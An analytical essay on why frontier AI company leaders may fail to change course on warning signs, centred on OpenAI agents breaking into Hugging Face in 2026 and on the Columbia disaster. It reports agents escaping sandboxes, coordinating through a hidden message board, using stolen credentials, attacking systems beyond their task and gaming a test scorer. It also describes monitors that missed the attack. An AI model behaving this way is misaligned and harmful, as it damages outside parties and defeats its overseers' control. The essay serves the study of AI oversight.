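# Why the leaders of frontier AI companies may fail to change course on warning signs

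## Who decides at an AI company, and what counts as a warning

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their staff test each new model for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also look for misalignment, where a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers did not intend and would not approve of. Several developers have promised to slow down or stop if they find evidence of serious danger.

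Such evidence is usually a warning sign, an observation that raises the probability that a model is dangerous or misaligned without proving it. For example, a test score may come out close to a limit, or a model may do something alarming once and never again. Leaders can have engineers fix the fault while everything else continues, or they can change course, which means stopping, delaying, withdrawing or limiting a model or a whole programme. Psychologists and sociologists have spent decades studying why leaders in other industries carried on when they had reason to stop. Applying that research to AI companies requires knowing who in such a company can stop what.

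### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results call for which safeguards or limits. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses all twelve against 65 criteria and notes that new laws increasingly treat such frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies mainly on two thresholds, High and Critical, which the company defines for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release,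 while a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI undertakes to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company judges that it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

Fortune (2026) described the framework as a voluntary commitment, although the European Union's AI Act requires frontier developers to adopt some policy of this kind. OpenAI wrote a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for that law and a Californian one. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the older framework's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, relies instead mainly on a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. In the reports,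 the company estimates the danger from its models and, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, gives its reasons for continuing.

### Who can stop the work

At OpenAI, on-call staff are the first people to hear of trouble. Automated detectors monitor models that use tools in training and testing, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is the rule, stated or not, on whether someone must show safety before work continues or danger before it stops. For this class of alarm, the burden is on showing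 safety, so the teams are expected to pause if they are unsure.

Research leads plan the training runs and are responsible for their progress. A lead can presumably halt one of their own team's jobs, but a pause across many teams has to come from someone more senior.

Questions about a model's abilities follow a slower path. Before a release, staff run automated tests with pass marks the company has set in advance, and compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior people from different parts of OpenAI. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper investigation. If the model has crossed one, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards suffice. It then makes a recommendation, which top management can approve or reject. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and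 non-disruptive as possible", so the advisers start with a preference for smaller interventions. Who runs the tests is now disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, sits above management. The remit of its Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, covers safety practices across OpenAI, including the for-profit business. Management briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, as OpenAI announced when it made the committee independent. The directors therefore get at least some of their information from the executives they oversee.

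Anthropic also has a board, some of whose members are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. Under the April revision of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust receives regular briefings, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The board and the Trust must both give their approval when the company's case for going ahead depends partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Anthropic also states that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but its leaders have no duty to do so beyond what the policy requires.

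### The decisions open to them

The people nearest to the evidence can usually make only the cheapest decisions. In rough order of cost, the choices are these:

1. Stop one test. Staff halt a single job and lose some hours of work. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent, working on a training exercise in web search, used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot.
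2. Stop a training run. Expensive computers stand idle or go to other work, and every later step slips. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
3. Delay a release. The developer gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.
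4. Withdraw a model. Customers have by then built products and habits on it, and they bear some of the cost. Withdrawal also works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. If it has let people download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot call back the copies.
5. Slow the whole programme. Leaders hold back one model after another while their spending commitments run on and rivals keep working.

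The order is approximate, since a long hold on the largest training run may cost more than withdrawing a model that few people use. The September case also shows that a small decision can lead to a larger one. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gave the sequence from OpenAI's own report in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Monitors caught the agent within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added barriers at two independent layers. Because OpenAI paused this work for eleven days, rather than only stopping the job and fixing the fault, its response was a change of course, though a short one.

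If the alert was of the highest priority, the stop came about two hours later than expected under the August rule. In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central switch that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. But the switch does not shorten the deliberation before that decision.

By late summer 2026, no leading developer had slowed its whole programme for long. OpenAI came closest in August, with measures it described as temporarily slowing "the pace of scaling". Anthropic held that it did not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios noted that neither company was stopping.

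### Three kinds of warning

The most orderly kind of warning is a capability test result near a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and tightened security and monitoring in response. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. Leaders therefore had to act for more than three weeks on the possibility that Astra met the threshold.

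Sometimes more testing does not settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy once required a written case about misalignment risks for any model able to automate AI research to a set degree. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of that threshold, but conceded that ruling out the capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgment than the company liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Both responses put some of the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe.

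Misbehaviour during testing or internal use is harder to grade, because it has no pass mark. OpenAI described an internal model that had found a faster way of training a small language model. It was told to report the result only on the company's internal chat service, but the rules of the exercise called for posting results on a public website, and the model followed the rules. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox (the sealed environment meant to cut it off from outside), found one and posted the result. Earlier models had given up at that point. One engineer could read the log and blame contradictory instructions, while another could read the same log and see a model that defeats security barriers when they are in its way.

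The remaining kind of warning is a real incident, in which a model affects people or systems outside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* records that in July 2026 the company's models got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it. Even when nobody disputes that an incident happened, its significance can be unclear. Experts told Fortune that the breach might mean OpenAI had already crossed its own Critical threshold.

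### Where a warning can fail

A warning has to pass several points before it changes anything, and it can fail at each of them.

A warning sign may go unnoticed. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses it considered riskiest, not every run in which models used tools. Tests can also miss an ability if testers don't draw it out, for instance by letting the model reason at length or by taking the best of many attempts. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked these basic techniques, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. A low score may still reflect a weak test, so OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do.

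Somebody may also see the warning and not pass it up. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident from sources including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff then judge whether the event qualifies as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. They have to sort the reports because the chief executive cannot read every alert. But a report loses detail each time someone shortens it, and one that staff classify as minor may go no further, even if everyone acts in good faith.

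Leaders may also receive the warning and not believe it. They may think it is a false alarm or the result of an artificial test, and often they will be right. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deeper investigation, which may resolve the doubt but takes time.

Finally, leaders may believe the warning and not act on it. They may think that they would lose too much by stopping, or that a less careful rival would take their place. Anthropic could even do this openly, since, as GovAI points out, its Risk Reports allow it to declare the industry's overall risk unacceptably high and still proceed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of any pause would depend on "market pressures" as well as on how hard it is to verify alignment.

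From outside, these failures look alike because the company carries on in every case, as it also would if its leaders had weighed the evidence properly and rightly decided to continue. But the failures need very different remedies. Better detectors help if nobody saw the warning, but achieve little if the board saw it and preferred to keep its release date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would mainly address disbelief, since silence or doubt would no longer be enough to keep a run going. It would help much less against a danger that no one had thought to look for.

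### How researchers study such failures

Laboratory researchers assign people at random to different conditions, for example by making half of them responsible for an earlier decision that has gone badly. If the two groups then choose differently, the researchers can say what caused the difference. But their subjects are often students, who decide within an hour and have little to lose. Field researchers observe or interview real managers over months or years, and can follow bad news from one office to the next. However, they cannot rerun events with one thing changed, and they see only the organizations that let them in.

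Accident investigators often have legal powers to obtain memos and question witnesses, so they can reconstruct who knew what and when. But because they start from a disaster, they know which signals mattered, while the people involved did not. They also seldom count how often similar signals were not followed by a disaster. The public record is thinner for AI companies than for a crashed aircraft or a lost spacecraft. Much of what outsiders know about the decisions of 2026 comes from the companies' own accounts.

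## What OpenAI knew before its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task) broke into Hugging Face. This is the best documented case of an AI company continuing its work despite warning signs. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the agents' actions from April onwards and notes in several places what staff had already seen. Employees saw parts of the behaviour behind the attack in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. As far as outsiders can tell, staff, on-call responders and the leaders of incident response let it continue. There is hardly any evidence of what the company's top executives knew or thought before 19 July.

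### The first signs, in May

The agents worked in sandboxes, many of them without internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a store that OpenAI ran inside its own network. The earliest known sign of trouble is a file that an agent wrote to this store on 20 April. On 8 May, in a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It kept trying for a long time and attempted to reach the internet through the store, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a protein database file it lacked. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

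By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information they had exchanged there. On the same day other agents found the credentials of six Hugging Face users exposed online and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode to the July break-in, but agents were already using strangers' Hugging Face accounts less than seven weeks before they attacked the company.

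Around this time, a team at OpenAI observed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but training continued. OpenAI has not said which team it was, how much the team saw, how the team interpreted it, or whom the team told.

By continuing, OpenAI lost the benefit of the warning and also let its agents keep learning from what they were doing. In some cases an agent got round an obstacle, completed its task in an unintended way and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and scored highly. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more frequent over a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. The agents that set up a new message board in July had trained during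 the weeks when the first one was open. A halt in late May would have cut short some of that practice. It is unknown whether it would have produced a better-behaved model, since agents also learned to cheat on tasks that had nothing to do with the store.

### The June alert and the July repair

In late June OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day a security tool flagged something in the research network that was scanning other machines for openings. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

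OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have thought the test was working as planned, since ExploitGym instructs models to attack software, but it did not call for agents to send each other messages or to attack the network it ran on. It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI used the word "advised", so somebody more senior could have made the decision on the staff's advice, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the on-call staff made it themselves. Whoever decided, the burden of proof in practice was on showing danger, whereas the rule OpenAI announced in August for the most serious alarms puts it on showing safety.

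The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July their traffic overwhelmed the store and crashed it. An alert brought in incident responders on 5 July. They found a user account that agents had created and other signs that someone or something had taken over the store with administrator rights. They took the store offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the store. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

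The repair was quick and competent, but OpenAI says the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. Either this knowledge did not reach the people handling the outage, or it reached them in a form that meant little to them. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board, which removed the most visible symptom. Staff had preserved the old store's contents, so the messages were presumably still available to read.

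Given what these leaders knew, restarting the tests was defensible, because they had fixed the compromised server. Someone who knew about both the outage and the agents' messages would have had a much better reason to keep the tests off, because those agents had been cooperating for weeks to get around the company's controls.

### From the restart to the disclosure

The repair held for about two days. Early on 8 July agents reached the public internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. On 10 July an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials there. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged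 cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had also accessed five customer datasets.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security tool flagged odd use of credentials inside OpenAI. By then agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and Axios reports that they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had taken the same ones. OpenAI disclosed its role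 on 21 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, estimates that the company's present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, though OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve its monitors on the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. Better detection might well have prevented the events of July. It would have helped less in May and June, when people had already seen the behaviour and the work continued anyway.

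### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

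The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement, on 21 July, that they were after the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they put most of their effort into ways of fooling it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

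The May notes were requests for missing files, and an engineer who found them might reasonably have thought the agents were cutting a corner. It would have been hard to predict from those notes that hundreds of agents would divide up the work of deceiving a scorer. By the end of June, though, it was easy to make the narrower prediction that agents stuck on a task would again help each other get onto the internet.

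METR did not examine how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings, so the only account of who knew what is OpenAI's own. METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI set the period they investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. The training incidents of May and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where noted. It also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls in the drafting, although it stands by its findings.

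### OpenAI's response and its explanation

OpenAI moved fast after 19 July, stopping ExploitGym within a day or so. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down and had locked away their weights, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model behind the attack and of models derived from it. Executives first appear in the record at this point, receiving regular reports from the teams handling the response. The company also briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. The statement of 21 July did not mention that staff had seen anything in May or June. OpenAI's employees first spoke publicly about the May activity on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*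 (Forlini, 2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It gave two reasons for slowing down: the breach and early evidence that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. The pause therefore cannot be attributed to the breach alone. OpenAI wrote that its measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

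OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ in what they admit about the early signals. The technical report says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", which concedes that the information was available. The shorter account says that they "should have", which concedes that someone made a mistake. It also lists, among the causes of the incident, weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs of misalignment.

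OpenAI is less critical of itself in the technical report, which attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. But OpenAI's own chronology includes an impossible task and a very persistent agent on 8 May, and agents exchanging messages by 13 May. The pattern is also familiar to people who study rule-breaking. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies an old idea from criminology to the incidents of 2026: an actor under strong pressure to reach a goal tends to substitute its own means when the permitted ones are blocked. Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the idea fits what companies chose to disclose.

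When OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, gave the broader explanation that security controls had been insufficient and capabilities had grown faster than the company expected (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). The unexpected growth may explain why OpenAI built its sandboxes too weak. It explains the decisions of late May and 27 June less well, because by then staff had seen agents get past those controls.

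### The same signal in May and in September

On 20 September an agent in a training run got onto the internet again. This time OpenAI halted its frontier training.

| | Late May | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| What agents did | Reached the internet during training, left each other notes, used strangers' Hugging Face credentials | One agent reached the internet during training and put questions to a public chatbot |
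| Who noticed | An internal team | Automated monitors within 15 minutes, and human reviewers three minutes after that |
| Rule on stopping | None that OpenAI has published | For the gravest alerts, pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| What OpenAI did | Let training continue | Stopped the run after two and a half hours, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October |

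In September, the system meant to shut the run down automatically did not work, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July were not enough either. OpenAI decided on the wider pause separately, after it had stopped the run.

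Severity does not explain why OpenAI responded differently in May and September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI rated the September event as less serious than the earlier one but still decided never to restart the run. If anything, the agents in May had gone further, since they had written to another company's platform using other people's credentials. The internal team may have seen only a small part of this.

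Several other things had changed by September. Monitors now covered such runs, and staff had a rule for what to do when an alarm went off. OpenAI had also written a safety case, an argument for why the run was safe, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it stopped because its network controls had failed. As far as anyone knows, there was no safety case in May, so an agent reaching the internet did not contradict anything that anyone had signed. The company had also been through a public disaster by September. Fifteen states had told it to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena.

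These changes came together, so the comparison cannot show which of them led OpenAI to stop. It may have stopped because of public attention, or because of the monitors and the rule. Either way, OpenAI was able to halt its most valuable training over a signal no stronger than the one it had let pass in May. The comparison also rests on only two cases. Xinhua reports that, according to California, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and no published source shows how many of those led to a stop.

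### What the record leaves out

The most common complaint about OpenAI's report is that it leaves out the people involved. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words, "nor any OpenAI employee reasoning either". Mowshowitz believes that in the May episode a team saw the message board and decided not to interfere, halt work or tell anyone above it.

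OpenAI's text does not quite support that. It shows that a team saw something, that training continued, and that the leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the message board or of what it meant. The team may have judged the behaviour harmless, assumed that security staff were already dealing with it, or told a manager who let the matter drop. To prevent a repeat, a company would need to know which of these happened, but readers cannot tell from a report that names no one and quotes no messages.

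The law did little to make OpenAI disclose more. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving their most powerful models, but only once a model is on the market. The research model that did most of the damage was never put on the market.

Even less is known about the top of the company. Fortune (2026) reported that when journalists questioned OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, two days after the disclosure, he would not discuss the incident because the investigation was still under way. No published document shows whether Brockman, the chief executive Sam Altman or the board had heard of the message board before 19 July, or who argued for or against the pauses of August and September. The record therefore shows that staff and the company's middle layers decided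 to carry on, but contains very little about what top leaders deliberated. It does not support the claim that Altman brushed warnings aside, but neither does it clear him of responsibility, since executives decide how much monitoring to pay for and how easily staff can stop a run.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the company as a whole. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit seeks court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment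 without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by disclosing only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta had by then disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, which gives his claim some support. But it does not answer the charge that OpenAI in particular had several weeks' notice. Pusateri also said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

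The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for claims that it has yet to prove. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's chronology, in which the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation and OpenAI approached Hugging Face the next day. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring signs and missing them are very different failures, and the evidence published so far does not settle which occurred. Messages that staff wrote in late May and on 27 June might settle it if the court obtains them.

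## Ambiguous evidence, and when carrying on is a mistake

When an OpenAI team saw agents using a forbidden message board in May 2026, it had no proof that an attack would follow. Most warnings are not followed by disaster, so leaders who carry on after one have not necessarily made a mistake, even if disaster does follow. A fair judgment depends on what they knew at the time or could easily have found out.

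### Ambiguous threats and the recovery window

In *Facing ambiguous threats*, Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson (2006) studied how organizations respond to ambiguous threats, which are signs that may or may not point to a coming catastrophe. Competent people disagree at the time about what such signs mean. The drug company Merck, for example, played down early, unclear data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart trouble.

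Edmondson, Roberto and colleagues described the recovery window in a 2005 book chapter on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The window is the time between the first signal and the last moment when anyone can prevent the harm. Evidence usually improves as the window closes, so a leader who waits for certainty may get it too late to act on it. The people involved often don't know how long the window is.

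The Systems Thinker's *Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance* describes two ways leaders can respond to an ambiguous threat. In a confirmatory response, they assume their present beliefs are sound, look for data that fit them and wait to see what happens. In an exploratory response, they deliberately exaggerate the threat for a while, put a team to work on it, invite disagreement and run quick experiments. The confirmatory response suits routine production, where people have tested the assumptions many times, but it is dangerous when the technology or the conditions are new. According to Miller's *Ambiguous Threats*, Edmondson told a workshop at Harvard Medical School that "we're predisposed to a confirmatory response."

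Exploring a threat need not take much effort. Many hospitals give nurses a list of early signs of cardiac arrest and a team of specialists to call when they see one. The team quickly decides whether the sign deserves more attention, and Roberto and colleagues report that some hospitals have sharply reduced cardiac arrests this way. Leaders also have to ask employees to report warning signs. *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem* (Park and Tangirala, 2025) describes research in which employees were less likely to speak up about ambiguous threats, partly because they relied on leaders to make the decisions.

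### Columbia's sixteen days

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour relative to the shuttle (NASA, 2011). Foam had come off on most earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it, much as NASA had grown used to eroding seals before it lost Challenger in 1986.

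The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs what happened next from e-mails, logs and transcripts. Photo analysts noticed the strike on the second day. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its climb, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. They asked a manager to have the military photograph the wing in orbit. On 21 January the engineers assessing the damage made two more requests, one through a contractor's manager and one from Rodney Rocha, a leader of the team, to his own department. Rocha warned that without better images the estimates might range from acceptable to "horrible".

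On the morning of 22 January the military began looking into what it could do. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, and she never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Nobody had found out how good the pictures would be or what they would cost, and nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

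A contractor's manager told the engineers that they would get pictures only if they had a "mandatory need". To prove that need, they would have had to show that the wing was probably damaged, which required the pictures. The Board called this a reversal of NASA's usual rule, under which engineers had to prove that a situation was safe. Because those who feared danger now had to prove it, the lack of good evidence became a reason to carry on.

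The engineers also had a poor tool, an equation called Crater that predicted how deep a projectile would dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Earlier engineers had checked it against projectiles of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. The accepted limit for the projectile's diameter was two inches, and the analyst entered six. He had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it here.

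Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which meant that hot gas might burn through the wing during re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for the tile's tougher lower layer. Both points were true, but nobody had checked whether they held for anything as large as this piece of foam. For the wing's front edge, made of reinforced carbon, the team used a similar equation based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one scenario had the foam hitting the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged 21 degrees safe too. Spaceflight Now reported the inquiry's conclusion that the foam had breached the wing's front edge.

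On 24 January the engineers told the manager who ran engineering support for the mission that their analysis showed no threat to the flight but was very uncertain. An hour later he summarized this for Ham's team without their charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the debris. The evening before these briefings, a flight director had written to the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

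Ham and her colleagues did think about the danger. On 22 January she asked whether they could say that foam was too light to do serious harm, and a senior engineer answered "NO". She had called the official reasons for flying after an earlier foam loss "lousy". The Board accepts that the key managers asked the right question that day, but says that little came of it. It found that they were mostly thinking about the next launch, which a serious foam problem could have delayed. Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson, in a study summarized in The Systems Thinker, concluded that NASA had actively discounted the risk, split the analysis between disciplines and waited to see what would happen.

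### What a rescue would have required

Ham told a meeting on 21 January, "There is not much we can do about it." After the accident, the Board asked NASA to find out whether that was true. NASA first considered a repair, which it rated high risk. Spacewalking astronauts would have filled a hole in the wing with scraps of metal, held in place by a bag of water that would freeze.

The better option was to send another shuttle, Atlantis, which NASA was preparing for launch on 1 March. Ground crews working around the clock could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary test. Columbia's crew would have run out of the canisters that clean the air on 15 February, so Atlantis would have had five days to reach them. Its four astronauts would have faced the same risk from foam, and everything in the preparations would have had to go right.

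According to the Board, a rescue was conceivable if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, that the damage might be catastrophic. NASA withdrew its request for pictures that day. Columbia was in orbit for sixteen days, but managers had only about five days after analysts saw the strike in which to find the damage and still attempt a rescue. The first request for pictures came at the start of those five days, and Rocha's came late on the last. Pictures might not have been enough, since NASA's study assumed that they would be inconclusive and that astronauts would have to go out and inspect the wing. Nobody at the time knew the deadline, because nobody had worked out how a rescue might go.

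### A standard that does not depend on hindsight

Knowing that the crew died makes it hard to judge the managers fairly. A simple rule from decision theory avoids this problem by using only what people could have known beforehand. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of stopping and L the loss that stopping would avoid if the danger is real. Leaders who stop pay C in any case. If they carry on, their expected loss is p × L. They should therefore stop when p × L is greater than C, or

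p > C/L.

By this standard, carrying on is a mistake when p exceeds C/L, even if no disaster follows. A disaster doesn't by itself show that the leader was wrong to carry on.

L includes only the loss that stopping would avoid. If nothing can be done, L is zero and no evidence can justify stopping. Ham's remark amounted to a claim that L was zero. If that had been true, leaving the wing alone would have been reasonable, but she had not checked. The rule also applies to smaller decisions, such as whether to take a picture. For the picture, C was some interrupted experiments and the effort of turning the shuttle, against a chance of saving seven people. Even someone who thought serious damage unlikely should have wanted the picture.

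Suppose that stopping a training run would cost an AI company $200 million, and that if the model is dangerous, stopping would avoid a loss of $20 billion. The threshold for stopping is then a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. The company's leaders initially put this chance at 0.5%. They have an alarm that sounds in 60% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. An alarm is therefore six times as likely if the model is dangerous, so by Bayes' rule each independent alarm multiplies the odds of danger by six.

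| Independent alarms | Probability of danger | Expected loss from carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | $100 million |
| One | 2.9% | $590 million |
| Two | 15% | $3.1 billion |
| Three | 52% | $10.4 billion |

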